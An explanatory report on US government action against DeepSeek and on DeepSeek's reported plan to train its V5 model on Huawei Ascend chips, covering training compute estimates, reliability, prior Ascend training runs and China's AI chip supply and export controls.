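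Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that finding every such product will be difficult. A company can train DeepSeek's open weights further and sell the result under a new name. A contractor may buy a program from a company that rents its AI model from a second company, which built the model from DeepSeek's weights. The contractor has to rely on what each supplier knows and discloses. Companies with many federal contracts may find it simplest to stop using DeepSeek's models altogether, including in work for private customers that the order does not cover.

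### China's reply and other US measures

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded on 20 October by accusing the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicising technology and trade, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a TechCrunch report. Mao said China would protect the rights and interests of its companies, but announced no countermeasure. In the quoted remarks, Mao did not address the specific claims about servers, data collection or Chinese law. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment.

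South Korea had already restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025, also because of concerns about data collection and leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

Congress had already restricted DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems in a law passed in December 2025, TechCrunch reported. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, summarises what appears to be the same provision. The provision bans the DeepSeek application and any successor from these systems and requires the Director of National Intelligence to write standards for removing it, including from systems that contractors run. It allows exceptions for national security work and research if the agency takes steps to reduce the risk. The DHS order extends the restrictions to ordinary civilian systems,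 and its language on third-party products appears to go further than a ban on an application.

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI published an advisory about a different concern, the copying of American models. They wrote that DeepSeek and five other Chinese AI companies had taken "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from leading American models since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

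The technique is called distillation. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The American companies object because their terms of use forbid customers from training competing models this way.

The amounts in the advisory are small compared with pre-training. Ten billion tokens would be only 0.03% of the 33 trillion on which DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro. Copied answers are far more useful in post-training, where a modest number of good examples can teach a model to reason through a problem or use a tool. They also save computing power, because the developer generates and checks fewer failed attempts of its own. That would particularly appeal to a company short of chips. But distillation cannot replace pre-training, for which DeepSeek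 would still need Nvidia's chips or Huawei's.

DHS could not have relied on the advisory, which appeared more than six weeks after the order's date. The order also concerns what American agencies might give to DeepSeek, a different danger from Chinese companies taking from American models, which the advisory addresses. Other Chinese developers, including Moonshot AI and Alibaba, have faced similar accusations of copying, but the order names only DeepSeek.

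### Private users and the work with Huawei

The order does not stop private companies or individuals in the United States from using DeepSeek. They can install the app, pay for DeepSeek's online service or download the weights. American cloud companies can still offer DeepSeek's models to private customers, as Amazon and Microsoft have done since early 2025, if they keep the models out of their work for civilian agencies.

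The order also does not restrict the chip partnership. DHS used a law about government purchases, which gives it no authority over what DeepSeek buys from Huawei or which engineers work in DeepSeek's offices. The lost sales are unlikely to matter much, because some agencies had already blocked DeepSeek and the company earns nothing when an American company runs its free model weights.

Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, as the Commerce Department did with Huawei in 2019, would have affected its business more than the removal order. As of mid-June, the government had held off on listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies it considered security risks, according to *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026).

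The US measure that comes closest to addressing the partnership is a Commerce Department warning from 13 May 2025. It said that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend chips, including the 910B, 910C and 910D, anywhere in the world, risked breaking US export rules. Those rules forbid people to buy, use, finance or service a product if they know that someone broke the export rules in making or supplying it. The department reasoned that advanced Chinese AI chips were probably designed with American software or made with American equipment, and that Huawei would have needed a licence for that. A buyer who knows this could therefore be breaking the rules as well.

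The department first announced that using Ascend chips "violates" the export rules, then softened this within days to a warning about the risks. China's Commerce Ministry replied that anyone who helped enforce the American measure might be breaking Chinese law. A company with business in both countries could therefore be penalized whichever country's rules it followed.

Huawei announced the Ascend 950 four months later, so the guidance could not name it, but the same argument would apply if Huawei or its factories used American technology for that chip. DeepSeek's use of the 950DT would then be a possible violation, but American officials can't inspect a data centre in Inner Mongolia and would struggle to collect a fine from a company in Hangzhou. They could punish DeepSeek by cutting it off from American technology, though it already cannot legally buy Nvidia's best chips.

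The warning is a greater threat to companies outside China that depend on American suppliers or customers. A cloud company in Europe or the Gulf might want to buy Ascend 950s to run DeepSeek's open models, now that DeepSeek has published the necessary software. But it would have to consider whether it could lose access to Nvidia's chips as a result.

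## November 2026: the plan to train DeepSeek V5 on Ascend

On 3 November 2026 the STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, reported that DeepSeek planned to pre-train its next large model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. It cited several unnamed people in the supply chain. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train R2 on Ascend in 2025 and failed.

### Where the details come from

The STAR Market Daily's text, which 东方财富网 republished, specifically mentions pre-training, while many earlier reports mentioned only "training". The text doesn't specify which Ascend chip DeepSeek will use for V5, or when.

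Those details come from another Chinese outlet, Caiwen. 金融界's *DeepSeekV5被曝计划采用华为昇腾950训练，项目指向2027年落地* (2026), an AI-generated item that relayed Caiwen's account the same day, said the Ascend 950 would be the main training hardware and the target was 2027. Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) gave the same chip and year a day later, while TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) kept to the STAR Market Daily's version. The chip and the year therefore have weaker support than the plan to use Ascend.

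People in the supply chain may know what DeepSeek has ordered but are less likely to know its training schedule. Radar Digital's *DeepSeek V5 could be trained with Huawei Ascend 950 in 2027* noted on 4 November that DeepSeek had not confirmed the plan or announced a launch date for V5. On 6 December, 中财网's *国模国芯加速协同 昇腾950DT承接DeepSeek大模型推理* (2026) still described only inference work for the 950DT.

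The accounts also differ on what Ascend did for V4. Caiwen wrote that it handled only inference. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V5预训练计划采用华为昇腾芯片* (2026), the STAR Market Daily wrote that DeepSeek had "mainly" used it for inference, which leaves room for some training. The Chinese broker 东吴证券 (2026) stated in a figure caption that Ascend chips had taken part in training V4-Flash and that work to adapt V4-Pro's training to Chinese chips was under way. DeepSeek has not confirmed this either, and "taking part" could mean anything from a few tests to most of the post-training.

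### Whether the reports can all be true

| Reported | Source | Chips | Use | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | Bloomberg | at least 160,000 950DTs for Inner Mongolia | inference only | depends on Huawei's output |
| 19 October | The Information | 950DT, number unknown | training, stage unknown | starts by the end of 2026 |
| 3 November | STAR Market Daily | Ascend | pre-training V5 | unknown |
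| 3 November | Caiwen | Ascend 950 | training V5 | 2027 |

These accounts are compatible, because Bloomberg's sources described one order for one site, and DeepSeek could buy other chips for training or install them elsewhere. A small test or post-training run in December 2026 would fit The Information's account, and pre-training V5 could follow in 2027. A careful team would probably work in that sequence. It could train a small model on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, check that the prediction error falls similarly on both, and only then commit thousands of chips to V5.

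DeepSeek may also have changed its plans. According to TechNode, in September it "currently" had no plans to train on the Inner Mongolia chips. It could later move some of them to training if the network between them is good enough, and ten thousand chips would be only 6% of the order.

The reports contradict each other only if Bloomberg's sources meant that DeepSeek had no plan to train on any Ascend chip. They probably did not mean that, because Liang reportedly told investors later that month he expected training chips from Huawei within months.

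DeepSeek may train V5 on the 960DT as well as the 950. Huawei reportedly plans to send DeepSeek most of its 960DTs from the first quarter of 2027, and the STAR Market Daily's wording would cover those too. But mixing two generations in one training run is awkward, because the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones unless they get more of the work. DeepSeek could more easily pre-train on one generation and use the other for experiments or post-training.

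### How long the arithmetic takes

DeepSeek has not published V5's size, but its earlier models give a sense of scale. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Ten thousand chips with a top speed of 1 PFLOP/s, which is the 950DT's speed at FP8, would need

3.3 × 10^24 ÷ (10,000 × 10^15 × 0.30) ≈ 1.1 million seconds, or 13 days,

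if they did useful arithmetic at 30% of their top speed. This percentage is called utilisation. The table shows how many days the same 10,000 chips would need at other levels, and for the V4 models, which took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations (Flash) and 9.7 × 10^24 (Pro).

| Utilisation | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 days | 29 days | 112 days |
| 15% | 25 days | 19 days | 75 days |
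| 20% | 19 days | 14 days | 56 days |
| 30% | 13 days | 10 days | 37 days |
| 40% | 10 days | 7 days | 28 days |

Reaching 30% of the 950DT's top FP8 speed would be hard. DeepSeek used 2.788 million H800 hours to train V3, a figure that *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) repeats. Each chip therefore averaged about 330 trillion useful operations per second, or 16% of the H800's top FP8 speed. To reach 30%, DeepSeek would have to use Huawei's chip almost twice as efficiently as it used Nvidia's.

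Published utilisation figures are often higher because developers divide by the chip's lower 16-bit speed. By that measure, V3's training reached 33%. If DeepSeek trained on the 950DT with 16-bit numbers, the top speed would be about 0.5 PFLOP/s, and 30% of that would match the table's 15% row. Developers also use different top speeds for the same number format. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a study of training on Ascend supernodes, uses about 353 TFLOP/s for each processor, while half of a 910C's 780 TFLOP/s would be 390. A run that reached 33% of the first figure would reach 30% of the second.

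Low utilisation is common on Nvidia's chips too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pre-training run on B300s that reached 21% of their 16-bit speed when it ran smoothly. That figure leaves out the core of attention, where the model compares tokens with one another, but this was only about 2% of the arithmetic.

Training V5 will probably take more computation than training V4-Pro. If V5 used 100 billion parameters per token and DeepSeek trained it on 50 trillion tokens, training would take 3 × 10^25 operations. Ten thousand 950DTs would need 116 days at 30% utilisation, or 231 days at 15%.

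Liang reportedly estimated that a top model might need 200,000 Ascend 950s. At 15% utilisation, that many chips could repeat V4-Pro's pre-training in less than four days, so his estimate implies a much larger computing job. He may have had a far bigger model in mind, or included the many experiments before the main run and the post-training after it.

### How failures grow with the cluster

Suppose again that each chip fails once in five years (43,800 hours) on average, and that failures are independent. A cluster of N chips then loses one every 43,800 ÷ N hours on average. The chance of a whole day without a failure is e^(−24N ÷ 43,800), which falls exponentially as N grows.

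The time lost to each failure depends on how often the engineers save the model and how quickly they can restart. If they save every hour, they lose half an hour of work on average, and a half-hour restart brings the total to one hour. Saving every five minutes and restarting in five would cut this to 7.5 minutes.

| Chips | Time between failures | Chance of a day without one | Time lost at 1 hour per failure | Time lost at 7.5 minutes per failure |
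|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44 hours | 58% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 4.4 hours | 0.4% | 23% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 26 minutes | almost zero | nearly all | 29% |

A method that works well on 1,000 chips can therefore be useless on 100,000. The calculation leaves out failures of cables, switches and power supplies, which also become more frequent as a cluster grows. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a run in which the slow period after each restart reduced average utilisation from 21% to 18%.

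Huawei's slower chips make this worse. DeepSeek would need 4.5 times as many 950DTs to match a cluster of B300s at FP8, and if the two chips were equally reliable, it would have 4.5 times as many chip failures during the same job.

New chips may also fail more often than mature ones. *SIGMA* (2025), a paper about training on newly introduced accelerators, describes frequent disruptions, new kinds of failure that keep appearing, and clusters with some portion always out of service. If each 950DT failed once a year instead of once every five years, a cluster of 10,000 would have a failure every 53 minutes on average. Huawei has not published failure rates for the 950DT, so DeepSeek's experience running it for inference is valuable preparation for training.

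### Stalls and sudden jumps in the error

A training run can also slow down while every chip keeps working. V4-Pro's largest batches contained 94.4 million tokens, so its 33 trillion tokens required at least 350,000 steps. If the run took 37 days, each step would last about nine seconds, and a link problem that added one second to every step would lengthen the run by four days. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that assigning servers at random in a cluster of 512 chips can make training two to three times slower because of congestion.

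*DeepSeek-V4* describes loss spikes, or sudden jumps in prediction error, during the training of the V4 models. Restoring an earlier copy of the model stopped the spikes only temporarily. DeepSeek's engineers traced them to extremely large numbers in the mixture-of-experts layers, which the router seemed to make worse.

DeepSeek found two remedies for the spikes. The first is to have the router use slightly older parameters than the rest of the model when it chooses experts, so that an extreme number does not immediately affect the next choice. This adds about 20% to the training time while it is active, so the software turns it on only after a spike. If it were active for 5% of a run, it would add 1% overall. The second is to limit certain numbers inside each expert, some of them to between −10 and 10. DeepSeek says both remedies work but it does not fully understand why.

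On a new chip, the same jump could also come from a faulty processor, a mistake in a kernel or rounding errors. Engineers would have to find the cause while thousands of chips sat idle or continued a run that might be worthless.

### Finding silent errors by repeating a step

One way to check for calculation errors is to repeat a training step and compare the results. This works only if a fault-free system produces exactly the same results each time, and ordinary kernels often don't.

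The reason is rounding. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Many kernels add partial results in whatever order they arrive, so the total can change from run to run even though nothing is broken.

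DeepSeek wrote kernels for V4 that always add numbers in the same order. In the backward pass of attention, for example, each processing unit writes its results to its own storage area, and the software then sums them in a fixed order. If a repeated step gives a different result, the engineers know something is wrong. Repeating one step in a thousand would add 0.1% to the computing time, though it would miss faults that occur between checks. For V5, DeepSeek would need Ascend kernels with the same property.

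### Accuracy and missing kernels

FP8 is another risk, because it could not be tested in training runs on the Ascend 910 generation. A small loss of accuracy may become visible only after trillions of tokens, when repeating the work would take weeks. DeepSeek could fall back on 16-bit numbers, but this would double the training time if the chips reached the same percentage of their top speed in each format.

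Sending corrections between chips also causes rounding errors. In a common method, each chip adds its own corrections to a running total, rounds the result and passes it on. For V4's experts, DeepSeek instead sends all the corrections for a given parameter to one chip, which adds them in FP32. DeepSeek sends them as 16-bit numbers, which halves the traffic.

To shorten them, DeepSeek uses stochastic rounding, which rounds each number up or down at random, with the closer value more likely. In the 16-bit format BF16, the next value after 1 is about 1.0078. Ordinary rounding always turns 1.002 into 1. Stochastic rounding turns it into 1.0078 about a quarter of the time, so the rounding errors average out over many numbers.

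V5 may also need kernels that DeepSeek has not yet written for Ascend, just as V4 needed new ones when DeepSeek changed the model's attention and the connections between its layers. V4 also introduced Muon, a method of updating parameters that needs the complete matrix of corrections. Older methods treat each number separately, so the software can split a matrix among chips at any point. *HyperParallel-FSDP* includes a version of Muon for Ascend supernodes, so other developers have begun to support the method on Huawei's chips.

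Even running a finished model on Ascend chips can take a lot of work. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes an attempt to serve two large models on 16 older Ascend 910 cards. The engineers had to patch the source code twelve times, turn off several performance features to get correct answers, and write extra software to handle recurring device faults. DeepSeek has a newer chip and far better access to Huawei's engineers, but it plans to train a model, which is much harder than serving one.

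### What developers have already trained on Ascend

According to the STAR Market Daily, there had been only doubt about whether a top Chinese model could complete pre-training on Chinese chips, and V5 would provide the first answer. In April, the South China Morning Post also described China's leading models as reliant on American chips for training. But Huawei had already pre-trained large models of its own on Ascend.

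*Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a model with 135 billion parameters that Huawei pre-trained on 13.2 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Ascend processors. It is a dense model, which means that it uses every parameter for every token. By the same rule of thumb, the run took

6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion ≈ 1.07 × 10^25 operations,

about 10% more than V4-Pro's pre-training. Huawei also had to deal with loss spikes, and reports that it eliminated them by changing how the model rescales numbers between layers. This is strong evidence that Ascend chips can get through a very large amount of training arithmetic. It is weaker evidence about V5, because a dense model has no traffic to and from experts. Huawei called the result competitive with DeepSeek's R1, but that is a 2025 standard.

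*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a model closer to DeepSeek's. The model has 718 billion parameters and, like V3, uses eight of the 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer for each token. To suit the model to its chips, Huawei simulated about 10,000 designs and picked one with 61 layers that represents each token as 7,680 numbers. Using that many numbers per token gives the chips more arithmetic to do for each byte they move, which suited Ascend processors because their memory and links were slow compared with their computing speed. The simulator predicted that one training step would take 15.5 seconds, and on the real system it took 17.2.

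Huawei raised utilisation from 18.9% on about 4,000 processors to 30.0% on about 6,000, partly by reducing waiting. Each group of processors held some of the model's layers and spent 19% of the time waiting for data from the group before it. Huawei cut this to 10.5% by giving each group two separate sets of layers, which let it start work sooner. Huawei also sent most expert traffic over the faster links within servers.

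The system processed 1.46 million tokens per second. At that rate, V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would take 117 days, compared with 54 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, even though the Ascend system had three times as many chips. The run shows that Ascend can train a large mixture-of-experts model, but each H800 handled about six times as many tokens per second as each Ascend processor, for models of similar size. The 950DT should do much better because it supports FP8 and has faster links, but Huawei has not published a comparable run on it.

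Two other Chinese companies have announced models trained on Ascend. iFlytek, a speech technology company on the US Entity List since 2019, worked with Huawei to build a cluster for more than 10,000 Ascend cards and says it trains its Spark models entirely on Chinese hardware. Its Spark X1.5, from November 2025, has 293 billion parameters and uses 30 billion for each token. It shows that a company other than Huawei can train a fairly large mixture-of-experts model on Chinese chips, though this one has less than a fifth of V4-Pro's parameters.

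Zhipu, a Beijing developer of language models, announced in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator with about 16 billion parameters, entirely on Ascend servers. Zhipu started the larger of the model's two parts from an existing language model with 9 billion parameters, so the project did not involve pre-training a language model from scratch.

*Intern Lumina U2* (2026), published in October, describes a more recent model for understanding and generating images, which its developers trained, tested and ran entirely on Ascend. It has 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. Adding one line of code redirected most of the program's CUDA calls to Huawei's software, but the team had to rebuild one component's attention because Ascend lacked the kernel it relied on. Moving an ordinary PyTorch model to Ascend had evidently become practical by then. But an image model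 is a poor guide to whether thousands of 950DTs can train a much larger language model for weeks.

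## Can Huawei supply China's AI developers by 2027?

Huawei reportedly aims to be the main chip supplier to Chinese AI developers by 2027, but that goal has no firm public source. The closest statement from the company came in September 2026, when Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees that Ascend chips should be able to run every AI model in China and beyond, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The article gives no date for this goal, although an AI-generated summary above it gives 2027. EconoTimes's summary of the October report on DeepSeek and Huawei doesn't mention such a goal.

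The 2027 date may come from a government target for the whole industry. In *China Is Expected to Significantly Increase AI Chip Production*, Zuhair wrote that Beijing was aiming for "100% self-sufficiency" by 2027 and cited an August 2025 Financial Times report that China would triple its output of AI chips.

With Nvidia mostly shut out of China, it is much easier for Huawei to be the country's main supplier of AI chips than to meet the country's demand. The main supplier only has to sell more chips than any other company, and its customers may still not get enough.

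### Who sells AI chips in China

Huawei may already sell more AI chips in China than Nvidia. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei's Eric Xu said in September 2026 that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's there. It also reports Huawei's admission that figures on Nvidia's share are hard to collect. In October 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

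In June 2026 analysts expected Huawei and Cambricon to gain a much larger share of China's AI server market (Deng 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*). *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, in Tom's Hardware, cites analysts who put the future share of all Chinese makers together at 90%. Epoch AI credits Huawei with about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese chipmakers produce. If both figures held, Huawei would supply roughly 70% of the market. Sales figures like these probably miss smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so they overstate Huawei's share of the computing power that developers use. According to The Straits Times, leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek still relied largely on Nvidia's chips for training.

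Nvidia's position changed several times in 2026. In January the US government began to consider, case by case, exports of the H200, which computes as fast as the H100 and has faster memory. Nvidia had to send the chips through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff. The government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). By May it had approved 272,000 accelerators, according to ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

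Beijing then held back most of the H200 chips. China had reportedly told state-funded data centres in late 2025 to use only domestic AI chips. In August 2026 it allowed the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under individual import licences. The US reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). AsiaOne reported that by early November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval.

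On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping H200s to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 25 October, or about 96,000 chips if each sold for $25,000. The figure of 600,000 is therefore too high unless Nvidia sold most of them in other quarters or had not yet counted the sales.

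A new US rule took effect two days later. Companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere that provide "significant" computing power to firms headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Chinese companies that had planned to use their H200s abroad, as Beijing wanted, may therefore need new American permission. Together, the two governments' policies have left Huawei with less competition than American policy alone would have.

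### Processor dies from SMIC and TSMC

SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's current processor dies, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for Rubin, according to Epoch AI. SMIC therefore needs about twice as much silicon for the same circuits.

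SMIC does not publish its capacity or yield for this process, but a rough calculation shows why yield matters. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of dies without one is e^(−defects per mm² × area). Epoch AI assumes for illustration that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² smartphone chips work, which implies 0.0026 defects per mm². At that rate,

- a 400 mm² die like those in the Ascend 950 works 35% of the time
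- a 665 mm² die like those in the 910C works 18% of the time.

A standard wafer has room for about 143 dies of 400 mm², so about 50 would be good, enough for 25 chips. Huawei can also sell many imperfect dies as slower versions, which raises the usable share.

If Huawei makes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, as Epoch AI estimates, it will need about 43,000 wafers, or 3,600 a month. Thirty million smartphone chips would take about 93,000 wafers at the same defect rate. Huawei could therefore make more AI chips by making fewer phones, if it uses similar processes for both. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that SMIC planned to double its capacity for this class of chips in 2026.

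Huawei has depended on TSMC as well. In 2024 it obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through the Chinese company Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. Sophgo has denied any business relationship with Huawei. At an assumed $10,000 per wafer, 80 dies per wafer and a 60% yield, that money would have bought about 2.4 million dies for the Ascend 910 series. Epoch AI estimates that from late 2024 to the end of 2025 Huawei made roughly 300,000 910Bs, with one die each, and 610,000 910Cs, with two. These chips needed at least 1.5 million dies, or 1.9 million if a fifth of the finished packages failed. The leftover dies would probably not cover all the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects in 2026, so SMIC would have to make the rest.

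### Memory, the tightest limit

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits Huawei's output more than processor dies do, in Epoch AI's analysis. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American restrictions took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI uses this stockpile to estimate how many more chips Huawei can make:

1. Thirteen million stacks of 16 gigabytes hold 208 million gigabytes. If Huawei got 80%, it had about 166 million.
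2. The 910Bs and 910Cs it had made by the end of 2025 contained 97 million gigabytes. With a fifth of packages failing, Huawei used up about 122 million.
3. The remaining 45 million gigabytes are enough for 280,000 working 910Cs, each with 128 gigabytes.

Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because smuggled memory probably left some of the stockpile unused in 2025. That brings the total to 430,000 more 910Cs in 2026, after which the stockpile is empty.

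The table gives Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. Epoch AI compares chips by dividing each one's arithmetic speed by that of Nvidia's H100. The breakdown by chip type follows from its method.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese, probably not HBM | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | foreign HBM, mostly from the stockpile | 430,000 | 339,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
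| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | about 880,000 |

Chips with foreign memory make up 43% of total computing power. The estimate of smuggled memory is very uncertain. Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors, which allegedly sent memory to China, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte.

The 600,000 H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong have about two thirds as much arithmetic speed as all the chips in this table combined. If that number is right, Beijing gave up a great deal of computing power to protect its own industry.

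Huawei depends mainly on the Chinese manufacturer CXMT to replace the foreign memory. According to SemiAnalysis estimates that Epoch AI uses, CXMT will increase the wafers it starts for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Each wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished AI chip, so much of the growth in one year reaches customers only in the next.

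A faster processor doesn't ease this shortage by itself. The 960DT is twice as fast as a 144-gigabyte 950DT but also has twice the memory, so each gigabyte of HBM supports the same amount of arithmetic in both.

### Packaging

Packaging joins the dies and memory stacks on a base with thousands of fine wires. China is relatively strong at this because foreign chip companies have sent packaging work to Chinese firms like JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Ascend packages work.

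Larger packages will be harder to make. A 950DT has two compute dies and four memory stacks. If each of these six parts has a 96% chance of being properly connected, 78% of the packages work. With twice as many parts, 61% would work, and each failure would waste more good silicon and memory. The 960 and 970 will need more silicon in each package, so packaging could become a tighter limit.

### Forecasts for 2026 and 2027

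In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Epoch AI now estimates the 2025 total at 800,000. Kessler may have counted only the chips that Chinese factories could make without foreign dies and memory.

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026 matches the number Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. The two figures are not fully independent, because Epoch AI took half of its total, the 750,000 950PRs, from press reports of Huawei's plans. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million Ascend dies for 2026, enough for about 800,000 chips with two dies each. That plan was a year older, and some of the difference may come from whether dies or finished chips were counted.

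Epoch AI expects Huawei's output from Chinese HBM alone to remain around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Its assumptions also allow a rough unit estimate for 2027. If CXMT's HBM production grows steadily between the dates above, the wafers for the 2027 chips will be about 3.7 times as many as for the 2026 chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75% to 70%, which reduces the growth to about 3.4 times. With unchanged yields, Huawei could make any one of these:

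- about 820,000 950DTs with 96 gigabytes
- about 540,000 950DTs with 144 gigabytes
- about 270,000 960DTs with 288 gigabytes.

If Huawei also made another 750,000 950PRs, the total would be between 1.0 and 1.6 million chips, with the computing power of about 650,000 to 790,000 H100s. That is less than in 2026, despite the growth in Chinese HBM, because the stockpile of foreign HBM will be gone. Better yields, more smuggling or more 950PRs could raise computing power above its 2026 level.

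If Huawei tripled its 2025 output, matching the tripling of Chinese output that Zuhair described, it would make a much higher number of chips, 2.4 million a year. The Financial Times report behind that forecast was about new factories for processor dies, while Epoch AI assumes in its model that memory runs out first. Both can be right, but Huawei needs both dies and memory for each 950DT it sells, so the lower range is more plausible for chips with HBM. The new factories could matter more for the 950PR, which probably uses more plentiful memory.

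### Who else wants the chips

DeepSeek's planned 160,000 950DTs equal half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. TechNode's report that the schedule depends on Huawei's production capacity is therefore plausible. Huawei also reportedly plans to give DeepSeek most of its first 960DTs, which would leave few for other customers.

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance need far more chips than Nvidia can now send them. iFlytek and Zhipu have trained models on Ascend and presumably want to continue. Huawei is also exploring sales to Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times, which would leave fewer chips for Chinese developers.

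The shortage is already affecting prices. The Straits Times reported that Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and told customers that components were scarce. If DeepSeek agreed to its price of at most $16,000 per chip before the increase, a new customer would pay up to $25,600, and Nvidia's chips would look like considerably better value to anyone able to buy them.

Other Chinese chipmakers, including Cambricon, Biren, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu-backed Kunlun, could fill part of the gap. Caixin Global (2025) described Cambricon, T-Head and Kunlun as introducing chips compatible with CUDA, which makes it easier for developers to move existing programs to them. Alibaba and Baidu also need a lot of computing power themselves, so they can design chips for their own models and avoid relying on a competitor in cloud services.

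But counting these chips overstates how much they add to China's total supply, because their makers compete for CXMT memory that would otherwise go to Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of that memory to drop to 65% by 2028.

### What 160,000 chips amount to

By raw speed at FP4, an Ascend 950DT is about a seventh of a B300, so DeepSeek's planned cluster equals

160,000 ÷ 7 ≈ 23,000 B300s.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026. DeepSeek's cluster is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, which Nvidia would produce in 31 hours at that rate.

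The cluster is also small next to the largest American ones. In October 2025 Amazon said that Project Rainier, which it built for Anthropic, had nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips in several data centres. Each chip provides about 1.3 PFLOP/s at FP8, for a total of about 650,000 PFLOP/s. DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would reach 160,000 PFLOP/s, about a quarter as much. Rainier was already running in October 2025, and DeepSeek's cluster was still a plan almost a year later.

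The figure of 23,000 is the least favourable way to count, since Nvidia gave the B300 extra circuits for FP4.

| Measure | One Nvidia chip equals | 160,000 950DTs equal |
|---|---|---|
| FP4 speed | about 7 | 23,000 B300s |
| FP8 speed | 4.5 | 36,000 B300s |
| Memory capacity, 96 GB version | 3 | 53,000 B300s |
| Income per chip in DeepSeek's own figures | 2.7 | 59,000 of the unnamed competing chip, probably a B200 or GB200 |
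| Memory bandwidth | 2 | 80,000 B300s |

DeepSeek intends to use the cluster for inference, so the last two rows better indicate how many users it could serve. None of the rows accounts for differences in software quality, the extra electricity, the links between so many chips or the delays while Huawei makes them.

### Did export controls help Huawei?

Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, has long argued that the controls give Huawei the Chinese market. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding that market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). On this view, DeepSeek would not have put so much work into Ascend if it could have bought the chips it wanted. Supporters of the controls see the partnership as a sign of how scarce computing power is in China,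 and think the restrictions keep it scarce.

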